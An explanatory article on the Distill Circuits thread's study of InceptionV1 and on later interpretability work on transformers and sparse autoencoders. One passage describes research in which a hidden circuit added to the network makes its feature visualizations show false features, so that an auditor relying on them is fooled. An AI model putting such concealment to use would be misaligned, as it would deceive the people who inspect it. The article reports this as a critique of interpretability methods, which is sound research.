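# The Distill Circuits Thread on InceptionV1 and How Far Its Lessons Carry Over to Transformers

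## The Circuits thread and its three claims

The Circuits thread is a series of nine articles about the inner workings of InceptionV1, a neural network that classifies images. Chris Olah and eight co-authors, most of them then at the AI company OpenAI, published it between March 2020 and April 2021 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. A trained network is a large collection of numbers that no person chose. Most research on explaining such networks had looked for simple accounts of their overall behavior, but Olah's group examined InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and connection by connection. This kind of work is now called mechanistic interpretability, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls the thread the field's original project.

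Most leading AI systems today are transformers, a different kind of network, and they work mainly with text. It is an open question how much studying an image classifier from 2014 can reveal about them. Transformers may not contain the same sort of structures, and even if they do, the thread's methods may not find them.

### InceptionV1

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, classifies photographs into 1,000 categories, including many dog breeds. According to the earlier Distill article *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, it won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, which uses a large collection of labeled photographs.

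The network is made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. This last step is called the ReLU (rectified linear unit). In symbols, the neuron's activation is a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), and the neuron "fires" when a is above zero. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's answers match the labels.

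InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron with the same weights at every position in the image. A neuron that detects eyes can detect them anywhere in the image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights. In a 5×5 convolution, the grid has 25 entries, each giving the effect on the later neuron when the earlier one fires at a particular nearby position. Someone who knows what both neurons detect can read the grid almost like a drawing. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, counting each one once regardless of how many positions it covers. The thread's organizers thought this was few enough for a group to work through. Layer names run from conv2d0 at the input to mixed5b near the output, and 4e:55 means neuron 55 in layer mixed4e.

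The grids in the thread's diagrams often show products of weights rather than raw weights. Many neurons sit behind a "bottleneck", a narrow intermediate step that saves computation, and for these the grids combine the weights on either side, ignoring the ReLU in between. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) warns that multiplying weights across layers can mislead, because if a neuron excites another in some situations and inhibits it in others, the two effects can cancel and the connection seems to vanish.

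### The nine articles

Distill called the format a "thread", a collection of short papers on narrow topics, with comments from experts in neighboring fields and an open Slack channel for discussion. It told readers to treat the contents as early exploratory research. The channel had more than 600 members by January 2021. In the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) put the number of active participants at about 20.

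The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), set out three general claims about neural networks. A second article sorted the neurons of the first five layers into groups. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether certain neurons really respond to curves, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) worked out the mechanism from the weights and rebuilt it by hand. Between those two articles, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) described the many rotated, rescaled and mirrored copies of the same feature that the network learns, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) described neurons that respond where fine detail gives way to coarse. *Visualizing Weights* collected the group's methods for picturing connections.

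The last two articles examined larger structures. InceptionV1 splits most of its layers into parallel branches, and *Branch Specialization* (2021) showed that neurons with related functions tend to cluster in one branch. Neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes of the University of Edinburgh added a comment on the parallel with brain regions. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) traced horizontal stripes in the final convolutional layer to the design choice of averaging activations over all positions just before the network's output.

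### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* compares its claims with three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann was right that the cell is the basic unit of living things but wrong that cells form much like crystals. Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative, but thought a strong version of what they believed was worth stating even if they risked a similar mistake.

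The claim about features reads: "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions." It adds that people can rigorously study and understand these features. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a floppy ear, that the network represents. In a layer with n neurons, the activations for a given input form a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. The simplest case is a single neuron, which is what the Circuits thread mostly studied.

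"Zoom In" claims that "features are connected by weights, forming circuits," and that these circuits can also be studied rigorously. A circuit is a part of the network made up of some features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them. If two features are neurons, the strength of their connection is the weight between them. If they are directions n₁ and n₂ in neighboring layers, and W is the matrix of weights between those layers, the strength is n₁Wn₂ᵀ.

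The boldest of the three claims is universality, which holds that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Zoom In acknowledges that its evidence for this is anecdotal, consisting of a couple of simple features found in several image classifiers.

These claims were all contentious in 2020. Some researchers took it almost for granted that networks contain meaningful neurons. Others had argued that image classifiers rely mainly on texture, or that neurons which seem to detect objects actually track something that tends to appear with them. Olah and colleagues agreed with the first group because they had spent thousands of hours looking at neurons. Their experience gave other people little reason to agree, so the thread's detailed case studies were meant to supply more evidence.

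"Zoom In" also presents the claims as advice about how to study networks, which can be good even where a claim is only roughly true. Universality matters a great deal to how researchers should proceed. If the same features form everywhere, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it for each new model. If they do not, researchers would have to start over with each model, and it makes sense to study only a few models that matter to society and, in the paper's words, "hope they stop changing every year." According to the paper, circuits research could continue if universality were false, but not if the claims about features and circuits were false.

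### Interpretability as a natural science

Olah and colleagues thought that interpretability in 2020 resembled what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a field without a paradigm, where researchers don't agree on what they are studying or how to judge results. People with a background in deep learning wanted benchmarks that would score interpretability methods, while people from human-computer interaction preferred user studies. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful, but an explanation can be useful, or at least popular with users, and still be false about the network.

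*Zoom In* proposes a third model, natural science, in which researchers study a network as a biologist studies an organism and make falsifiable claims about it. Such claims are hard to make about a whole network, because almost any generalization about its behavior has exceptions, but much easier to make about a circuit of a few neurons. Someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit a weight. For a small enough circuit, this becomes a mathematical question, since every number in it is known.

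In his talk, Olah described separate pathways in InceptionV1 for animal heads that face left and right. If this account is correct, removing the neuron for a right-facing head and neck should harm the classification of animals facing right. When the group removed it, the network did misclassify them. This is good evidence that the neuron has the function they assigned to it, though it may also have others that nobody thought to test.

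This rigor limits how much the work can explain. A true statement about a dozen neurons explains very little of why the network labels a particular photograph "husky". Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about behavior down into statements about circuits, but the thread never did this for the whole model. In 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of around 80% in the early layers, though this was the group's assessment of its own understanding. He also said that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and a year later Petrov and colleagues still listed the small scale of circuits work as a major limitation.

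### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A more specific obstacle was that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization, which optimizes an image to make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible, produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. This suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle resemblance between them. "Zoom In" calls such a neuron polysemantic and distinguishes it from one that responds to dog heads at any angle, which covers several cases but has a single meaning.

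Polysemantic neurons make circuit analysis harder because it depends on knowing what each weight connects. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time. For example, a strong positive weight from 4e:55 might matter because of cats or because of cars, and researchers can't tell which from the weight alone.

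One circuit suggested how these polysemantic neurons arise. Layer mixed4c contains a clean car detector, which fires when windows appear in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs before mixing them, which counts against the idea that it simply failed to tell them apart.

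Olah and colleagues named this superposition and explained it as a way to save neurons. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. When two features lie along nearly perpendicular directions, a later layer that reads one picks up only a little of the other. This interference does harm mainly when both features are present, so cars and dogs can share neurons as long as they rarely appear in the same picture.

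Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons are polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a tiny language model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Its text contains four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together, and each is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss (the error that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training will therefore favor the neuron with two meanings, although nothing here is in superposition. *Zoom In* had suggested training networks to have no polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried versions of this on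 language models and abandoned the approach.

Superposition is consistent with the claim that features are directions, but it makes the claim much harder to use. A patient researcher can examine every neuron in a layer, but the layer has infinitely many directions, and nothing in the network marks the meaningful ones.

### Transformers and sparse autoencoders

The same difficulty arises in transformers, which Olah and several colleagues turned to after moving to the AI company Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in terms that later work has largely kept. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector begins a running sum called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output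 to it, so the stream at any point is the original vector plus everything the layers so far have written. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and each head determines both where to read from and what to copy. MLP layers work on each position separately and consist of ordinary neurons, so they are the part that most resembles InceptionV1. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. The stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out no set of axes in it. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get exactly the same behavior. InceptionV1 applies the ReLU to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect single neurons to mean something,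 but there is no such reason for single coordinates of the residual stream. The stream is also crowded, since one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

The tool that researchers now use most often to look for meaningful directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained on the activations of the one under study. It rewrites each vector of activations x as

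x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here each dᵢ is a direction of length one, fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is the strength of feature i for input x, and b is a constant vector. The autoencoder computes the strengths from x with one layer of weights and a ReLU. Training penalizes the squared difference between x and its reconstruction. It also penalizes the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. There are usually far more directions than neurons. Bricken and colleagues took an MLP layer with 512 neurons and focused on a set of 4,096 features, learned from 8 billion activation samples. Recovering 4,096 numbers from 512 is feasible only if nearly all of them are zero for any given input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) developed the approach independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and their version can also take the residual stream or the output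 of attention heads as its input.

A low reconstruction error does not prove that the directions are the network's own units, and Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had found no satisfactory single measure of success. They were also more cautious than *Zoom In* and declined to say whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

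The method works on image classifiers too. A convolutional network has one vector of activations for each position in the image, and Gorton trained autoencoders on samples of these vectors from the first five layers of InceptionV1. One neuron in layer conv2d1 that the thread had left unclassified split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, color contrast and edge-like patterns. Gorton presented this and similar cases as examples and did not count how often such a split succeeds. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied layers mixed4a to mixed4e and found examples of features grouped by branch, as the thread had reported for neurons in earlier layers.

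## Close studies of single features in InceptionV1

The most thorough case study in the Circuits thread concerns ten neurons in layer mixed3b. Each fires for curves with a radius of about 60 pixels and a particular orientation. Olah's group chose curves because they fall between features that most researchers accepted, such as edges, and features that many doubted, such as ears and cars. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the input for the group to trace every connection back to the pixels.

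The claim that a neuron "detects curves" has several parts. The curve itself must cause the neuron to fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. The neuron should also respond to curves of many sizes, colors and textures, and to little else. Olah and colleagues also claimed that the ten neurons form a feature family, meaning that they detect the same thing at different orientations, and that together they cover the full circle of orientations. They gave seven arguments for this, four based on how the neurons respond to images and three based on the weights.

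### Evidence from the neurons' responses

Feature visualization always produced curves for these neurons, even when the group added a term that rewards varied results. The process starts from random noise and adds only what raises the neuron's activation, so curves are at least one thing that makes these neurons fire. But the method finds only extreme cases, so the image might not show whether a neuron also fires weakly for something unrelated.

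Photographs from ImageNet show more of the range of responses. The group looked most closely at neuron 3b:379, which fires in about 11% of cases. It responds most strongly to curves in the expected orientation and more weakly to curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Many of the strongest examples are pictures of clocks, so the neuron might detect clocks. To check, the group multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading to 3b:379, which shows what each earlier neuron contributed. The contributions came from the curved edges in the pictures.

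Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, then labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His categories were curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve and unrelated. Images that made the neuron fire strongly were reliably curves, but at lower activations his labels often did not match the neuron's response. Because strong firing is so rare, the group estimated that most ImageNet images he would label as curves produce little or no response. The group attributed this partly to labeling errors, so it did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects.

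"Curve Detectors" measures how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average activation. This average is ∫ a·p(a) da, where p(a) is how often activation a occurs, so a strong response counts for more than a weak one. Curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. The paper attributes the rest to mislabeled or noisy images, but 45% is a lot to explain that way. Cammarata did all the labeling, and after looking at hundreds of curves he had trouble telling faint curves from afterimages. Tracing the contributions of earlier neurons showed that many of the images he had marked as unrelated did contain subtle curves, but this check depends on how well those earlier neurons are understood.

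Drawn stimuli, a standard tool in visual neuroscience, avoid the labeling problem because the experimenter knows what is in the picture. The best drawn curves activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Color and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners produced some response when one side lined up with the preferred curve, and the response grew as the corners became rounder. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations. Drawings can also only rule out responses to shapes that someone thought to draw.

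For the joint tuning argument, the group rotated photographs that made one neuron fire. As that neuron's response faded, the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, but not that the thing is a curve. A plot of response against orientation also showed two large gaps in coverage and some smaller ones. The group thought "double curve" neurons, which each respond to two orientations, helped to fill these gaps.

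### The curve circuit

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle, combine into rough line detectors. These combine into cleaner line detectors and early detectors for small curves, which feed the full curve detectors in mixed3b.

The weights between an early curve detector and a full one form a 5×5 grid. If the two have similar orientations, the grid has positive weights along the arc, with zeros or small negative weights around it. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for a suitably angled piece of curve at each point along the arc. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

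The arithmetic is easiest to see with illustrative numbers, which do not come from InceptionV1. Suppose the full detector responds to arches, and early arch detectors connect to it through this grid:

```
0  0  0  0  0
0  2  2  2  0
2  0  0  0  2
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

Early detectors for cups, which are upside-down arches, connect through the same grid with −2 in place of 2. Each early detector outputs 1 where its own shape is present and 0.2 where the opposite shape is. The constant b is −1.

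- An arch that runs through the five nonzero positions gives 5 × 2 × 1 from the arch detectors and 5 × (−2) × 0.2 from the cup detectors. With the constant, the total is 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, and the neuron fires.
- A cup whose base lies on the three 2s in the second row, with its ends in the top corners, gives 3 × 2 × 0.2 from the arch detectors and 3 × (−2) × 1 from the cup detectors. The total is 1.2 − 6 − 1 = −5.8, which the ReLU turns into zero.

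Without the negative weights, the cup would have given 0.2 and the neuron would have fired weakly. Real early curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and the group called these responses "echoes". The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, which this kind of inhibition would explain.

The weight pattern rotates with the detector's orientation, so someone who understands one of the ten neurons understands most of the others. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar progression from lines to curves in a vision transformer, which takes an image as a sequence of patches.

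This account supports the group's reading because the weights look like arcs even though nobody designed them to. But it is incomplete, because many smaller weights also feed the curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues did not know what those weights do. In rare cases, they could make the detectors fire for a second reason.

Another argument comes from how later layers use the curve detectors. The detectors feed neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, through connections arranged as one would expect. The argument depends on understanding those later neurons correctly, which is not always easy. Neuron 4a:406, for example, looks like another curve detector, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The group thought of it as a detector for tilted circles and acknowledged that such decisions are partly subjective.

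The strongest of the seven arguments is the reimplementation. The group wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers without copying the trained values, producing a network with about 50,000 parameters. According to *Curve Circuits*, its curve neurons approximate those in InceptionV1 on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but are less robust to changes in color and texture. The algorithm is therefore enough to detect simple curves, but InceptionV1 must be doing something more to handle photographs.

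This work took months, although the group had expected it to take a week. Nobody could study all of the network's 10,000 neurons at that rate. The group argued that researchers can usually recognize a neuron's main function at a glance from a feature visualization and a set of photographs, as they had for curves. If so, the slow work is needed only occasionally, but most claims about the network then rest on the two quickest methods.

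### High-low frequency detectors

Curve detectors were in one way an easy test of the group's methods, because neuroscientists had already found them in animals and anyone might guess that an image classifier would have them. The methods might have worked only for intuitive features, or the researchers might have seen curves because they expected to. A feature that nobody had predicted is a better test of both possibilities.

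While cataloging the early layers, the group found fifteen neurons in mixed3a that each respond to a fine, busy pattern on one side of their field of view and a smooth or coarse one on the other. These patterns have high and low spatial frequencies, respectively. A typical trigger is the mesh of a microphone in front of a blurred background. The neurons also fire where no object ends, such as at watermark text, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

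The group drew test images with a different frequency on each side, then varied the angle and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together they covered all 360 degrees. All the detectors draw on the same two clusters of neurons in the previous layer, one for high-frequency textures and one for low-frequency textures. Each detector has positive weights from the low-frequency cluster on one side of its grid and negative weights on the other, and the weights from the high-frequency cluster follow the reverse pattern. Rotating this arrangement produces a detector for a different angle. These detectors therefore get their orientation mainly from the layout of the weights, whereas curve detectors get theirs from earlier neurons that are already oriented.

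To check that the clusters were real, the group used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of numbers as a combination of a few simpler patterns. The factorization split the weights into a high-frequency part and a low-frequency part. In further tests, each part responded to its own range of frequencies almost regardless of angle. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* cautions that InceptionV1's bottlenecks may have made the split unusually clean, although the group found similar parts in networks without bottlenecks.

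These neurons are probably useful because cameras often keep an object in focus and blur what is behind it. Eight of the 20 mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to the family help detect boundaries. Many of them respond the same way whichever side has the finer pattern, which makes sense if they only need to find where one thing ends and another begins. In some later neurons, negative weights from the family instead indicate that a surface continues.

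The group had not predicted this feature, yet the same methods gave a consistent account of it, from the textures it responds to through to the boundaries it helps detect. This answers the worry about intuitive features better than another study of curves could. However, the study was less extensive than the one on curves, with no labeled sample of photographs and no handwritten version of the circuit. The feature is also easy to describe once noticed, and the network may contain others that are hard to describe.

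### Can feature visualizations mislead?

Later work has scrutinized the group's quickest methods, especially feature visualization. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would also strongly activate it. People were right 82% of the time when shown feature visualizations, compared with 50% for guessing. When shown ordinary photographs, they were right 92% of the time, and were faster and more confident. Experts did no better than other participants.

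Photographs may win at this task because the new images are photographs too. Visualizations are supposed to help by separating what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by covering one of two patches in a photograph and asking people which change would leave the unit more active. People who saw visualizations chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no examples. Those who saw photographs did about as well as those who saw visualizations. The visualizations clearly carry some information, but on average people learned no more about causes from them than from photographs.

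Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that produce false visualizations. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images produced while optimizing a visualization. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a donut. Altering every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Whoever built a model could therefore fool an auditor who relied on visualizations.

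Olah's group studied an unaltered InceptionV1, so a second experiment is more relevant here. Geirhos and colleagues compared how the unaltered network processes photographs of a class and visualizations of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the network processed the two about as differently as it processes photographs of unrelated classes. The processing became more similar only toward the end. The test used units in the last layer, where each unit's correct class is known. It provides little evidence about a curve detector, which has only a few layers before it, but it casts doubt on visualizations of units deep in the network.

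The paper's theoretical argument applies at any depth. A visualization approximates the input that maximizes a function, and very different functions can share the same maximum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong further assumptions, knowing which inputs activate a neural network unit most and least does not guarantee a useful prediction of its response to any other input, or even of which extreme that response will be closer to.

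Most of this criticism does not apply to the work on curve detectors. The group measured the neurons' behavior on photographs and on drawings that covered many orientations and radii, rather than inferring it only from what activated them most. They also checked their account with a handwritten circuit. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend using visualizations to explore and combining them with other evidence, which is largely what the group did.

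The criticism is more serious for the rest of the network. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* compares a feature visualization to a variable name in a program, which replaces an arbitrary number with something meaningful. A wrong name can make a circuit look sensible when it isn't. Reading weights therefore depends partly on visualization, because someone first has to decide what the neurons that each weight connects detect. Photographs reduce the risk of a wrong name but don't remove it, and most neurons never underwent the tests that the curve detectors did.

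*VITAL* (2025) describes a method for making visualizations that cause activations closer to those caused by real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants found its images easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. This makes them more useful for guessing what a neuron responds to, but the guess still needs testing on other inputs.

### The missing curve detectors

These checks did not test whether single neurons were the right units to study. Gorton restudied the curve family using sparse autoencoders, whose features need not correspond to single neurons. She tested these features on the same kind of drawn curves the Circuits group used. Some closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to curves at intermediate orientations to which no neuron responded.

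She also examined mixed3b 359, one of the double curve neurons. The autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors with different orientations and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected this third feature was a flaw in the autoencoder, so she trained two more with a stronger penalty on activity. In these, the double feature was weaker and the two single ones were stronger. This fits the idea that the neuron holds two features in superposition, though the result depends on how strong a penalty the researcher chooses.

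The original neurons remain good curve detectors, so Gorton's findings do not overturn the earlier study. But they show that a list of neurons can miss features, even in the family that researchers had examined most carefully. The researchers had noticed gaps in this family but could not identify the missing features by looking at one neuron at a time. It is unclear how common such omissions are, because Gorton gives only examples. She also trained on only one branch of mixed3b and later found that many features spread across branches, so some probably remained hidden.

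In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton trained a related tool on 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each image. The tool automatically grouped features into families that largely matched those Olah's group had assembled by hand. It also recovered the difference geometry predicts between lines, which look the same after half a turn, and curves, which need a full turn.

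*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, questions whether the curve family consists of separate features at all. The study used an autoencoder whose basic unit is a block of several directions instead of one. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed loop, and the position on the loop gave the orientation. On this view, the ten neurons and Gorton's additional features each capture part of one continuous structure.

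The loop is more complicated than a circle. Fel and colleagues broke it down into waves that repeat once, twice or three times per turn, which account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance, respectively. The wave that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for that curve rotated 180 degrees. They use this to explain why some curve neurons respond to both.

An autoencoder built from blocks may find blocks where an ordinary one finds single directions, so Fel and colleagues also tested both kinds on artificial data made from known shapes. The block versions recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. The artificial data followed the researchers' assumptions about how networks store features, so this test shows that the method works if those assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether they hold in InceptionV1. If they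 do, the orientation of a curve is one feature with several dimensions, and *Zoom In* was wrong to treat each curve detector as a separate feature with its own direction.

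## Attempts to reverse engineer transformer language models

In InceptionV1, Olah's group could start from neurons that often had a recognizable meaning and grids of weights that showed how those neurons fit together. Transformers don't have the same starting points, and Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the circuits approach needed to be "significantly rethought" for language models. They began with transformers that had at most two layers, with attention heads but no MLP layers. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, has 96 layers and uses both attention heads and MLP layers.

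### How transformers differ from InceptionV1

Convolutional networks have nothing like an attention head. A weight in InceptionV1 always reads from the same offset, such as two positions to the left, but an attention head can read from different places in different texts. A head that always reads from the previous token amounts to an ordinary convolution, but another might read from the most recent verb, however far back it is. Researchers therefore have to explain both where a head reads from and what it copies.

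These are separate calculations. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. The head gives each position j up to i a score

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

and converts the scores into shares Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. It then adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ to the stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues call the part that sets the scores the QK (query-key) circuit and the part that moves information the OV (output-value) circuit.

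The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies two vectors and is linear in each. Unlike a weight in InceptionV1, W_QK gives the effect of a pair of properties, one at the reading position and one at the source, so researchers have to interpret both at once. For example, a head might give a high score when the current token is "she" and the source is a woman's name, though neither has this effect alone.

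The residual stream has no privileged basis, so researchers cannot study it one coordinate at a time, the way the Circuits thread studied individual neurons. But layers only add to the stream, so researchers can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer to get the direct connection between them. Such products could mislead in InceptionV1 because of the ReLUs between layers, but a transformer without MLP layers has no ReLUs. Once the attention shares are known, the multiplication is exact, apart from a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues set aside.

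### Reading the weights of small models

In a one-layer model of this kind, the scores for the next token are a sum over separate paths. The direct path from the current token to the output can only capture which tokens tend to follow which. Each head adds a path from an earlier token. Elhage and colleagues could therefore read off "skip-trigrams", patterns of three tokens such as "keep … in mind", in which a head at "in" reads from "keep" and makes "mind" more likely. In one model, though, 10 of the 12 heads mainly did something simpler, making tokens that had already appeared more likely to appear again.

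The weights also explained some odd mistakes. A head stores the link between "keep" and "in" separately from the link between "keep" and "mind". If the same head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". *Zoom In* had called for falsifiable claims like this one, which follows from the weights and which anyone can check against the model's behavior.

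With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full table of a single attention head's effects on the output has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression. No mystery remained about the algorithm, but nobody could hold the whole model in their head.

### Induction heads

The two-layer models contained a better example of an algorithm. Suppose a text mentions the name Dursley, which the model splits into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". When "Durs" appears a second time, the model can predict "ley" as follows:

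1. In the first layer, a "previous token head" copies information from each position to the one after it. The stream at the first "ley" now records that the token before it was "Durs".
2. In the second layer, an induction head compares the current token, "Durs", with the record of the previous token at every earlier position. The first "ley" has a matching record, so it gets a high score.
3. The induction head reads from that position, and its OV circuit makes the token there more likely to come next. The model predicts "ley".

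Induction heads need two layers because they rely on information that a head in the earlier layer has moved. A single layer can copy earlier tokens, but it depends on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow which. An induction head instead uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text. This is a simple form of in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt to the text it is given.

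Elhage and colleagues tested the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about language are useless there, but the heads still read from the right positions. The group also checked the weights, since if the account is correct, the QK circuit should match tokens with themselves and the OV circuit should copy them. Both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens reinforce themselves. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures. This check wasn't circular, because the group had chosen the heads for the strength of their connection to the previous token head, and that connection could have been strong without being positive.

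The paper later needed a correction because a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. Two of the induction heads turned out to use a second head that reads from the last several tokens. The basic mechanism was still correct, but the circuit was more complicated than the first diagram showed.

Induction heads show that researchers can still read an algorithm from the weights of a transformer. As with curve detectors, the explanation covered both what the heads do and how they do it, and it held up on artificial inputs. Elhage and colleagues also reported that large models form many induction heads from the same parts. Anthropic's follow-up, *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), explored the broader hypothesis that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. The two-layer result doesn't settle that, because larger models may have other ways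 to learn in context.

### The problem with MLP layers

MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Many attention heads also interact with MLP layers, so the methods that worked on attention-only models can explain less than the remaining third of the parameters.

In theory, MLP layers should have been the easy part to interpret. Unlike the residual stream, they have a privileged basis, and they have so many neurons that features should have less need to share them. Elhage and colleagues also worked out how to read a neuron's connections in a one-layer model. Multiplying the weights shows which tokens excite the neuron, either directly or through each attention head, and which next tokens the neuron makes more likely. The heads play the role of positions in InceptionV1's weight grids.

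But this only helps if someone can tell what the neuron means, and in most cases the group couldn't. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The group suspected that superposition made the other neurons hard to interpret. The Circuits thread's approach had failed at recognizing what a neuron detects, the step its researchers had most taken for granted.

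### From neurons to learned features

One response was to change the model. Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) replaced the activation function in the MLP layers, which increased the share of neurons that seemed to match concepts people understand. Some, for instance, responded to a particular token in a particular language. The approach kept the neuron as the unit of study, but it required training a new model and left some neurons hard to interpret.

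*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) instead studied how the problem arises, using networks small enough to understand completely. It found that superposition can develop during training if the useful features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. To see why sparsity matters, suppose a network must record whether features A and B are present but can store only one number. It can add 1 for A and subtract 1 for B, so that a positive number means A and a negative number means B. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each is independently present 10% of the time, sharing the number fails 1% of the time, while storing only A and assuming B is absent fails 10% of the time. But if each is present 90% of the time, sharing fails 81% of the time, while storing only A and assuming B is present fails 10% of the time.

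*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) studied features instead of neurons, without changing the model. Bricken and colleagues used a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, which they called the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To extract features, they trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on the MLP layer, the largest with 131,072. The set they studied most closely had eight features for every neuron.

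"Towards Monosemanticity" deliberately used a fairly weak method, the sparse autoencoder. A more powerful algorithm might find patterns in the activations that the model itself has no way to use. A sparse autoencoder has almost the same form as an MLP layer, so the patterns it finds are more likely to be ones the model can use. The autoencoder is also trained without information about what the rest of the model does with the activations. A feature's effect on the output was therefore a fairly independent check on what the feature represents, much as the connections to later layers had been for curve detectors. For example, a feature that seems to represent Korean text ought to make Korean tokens more likely.

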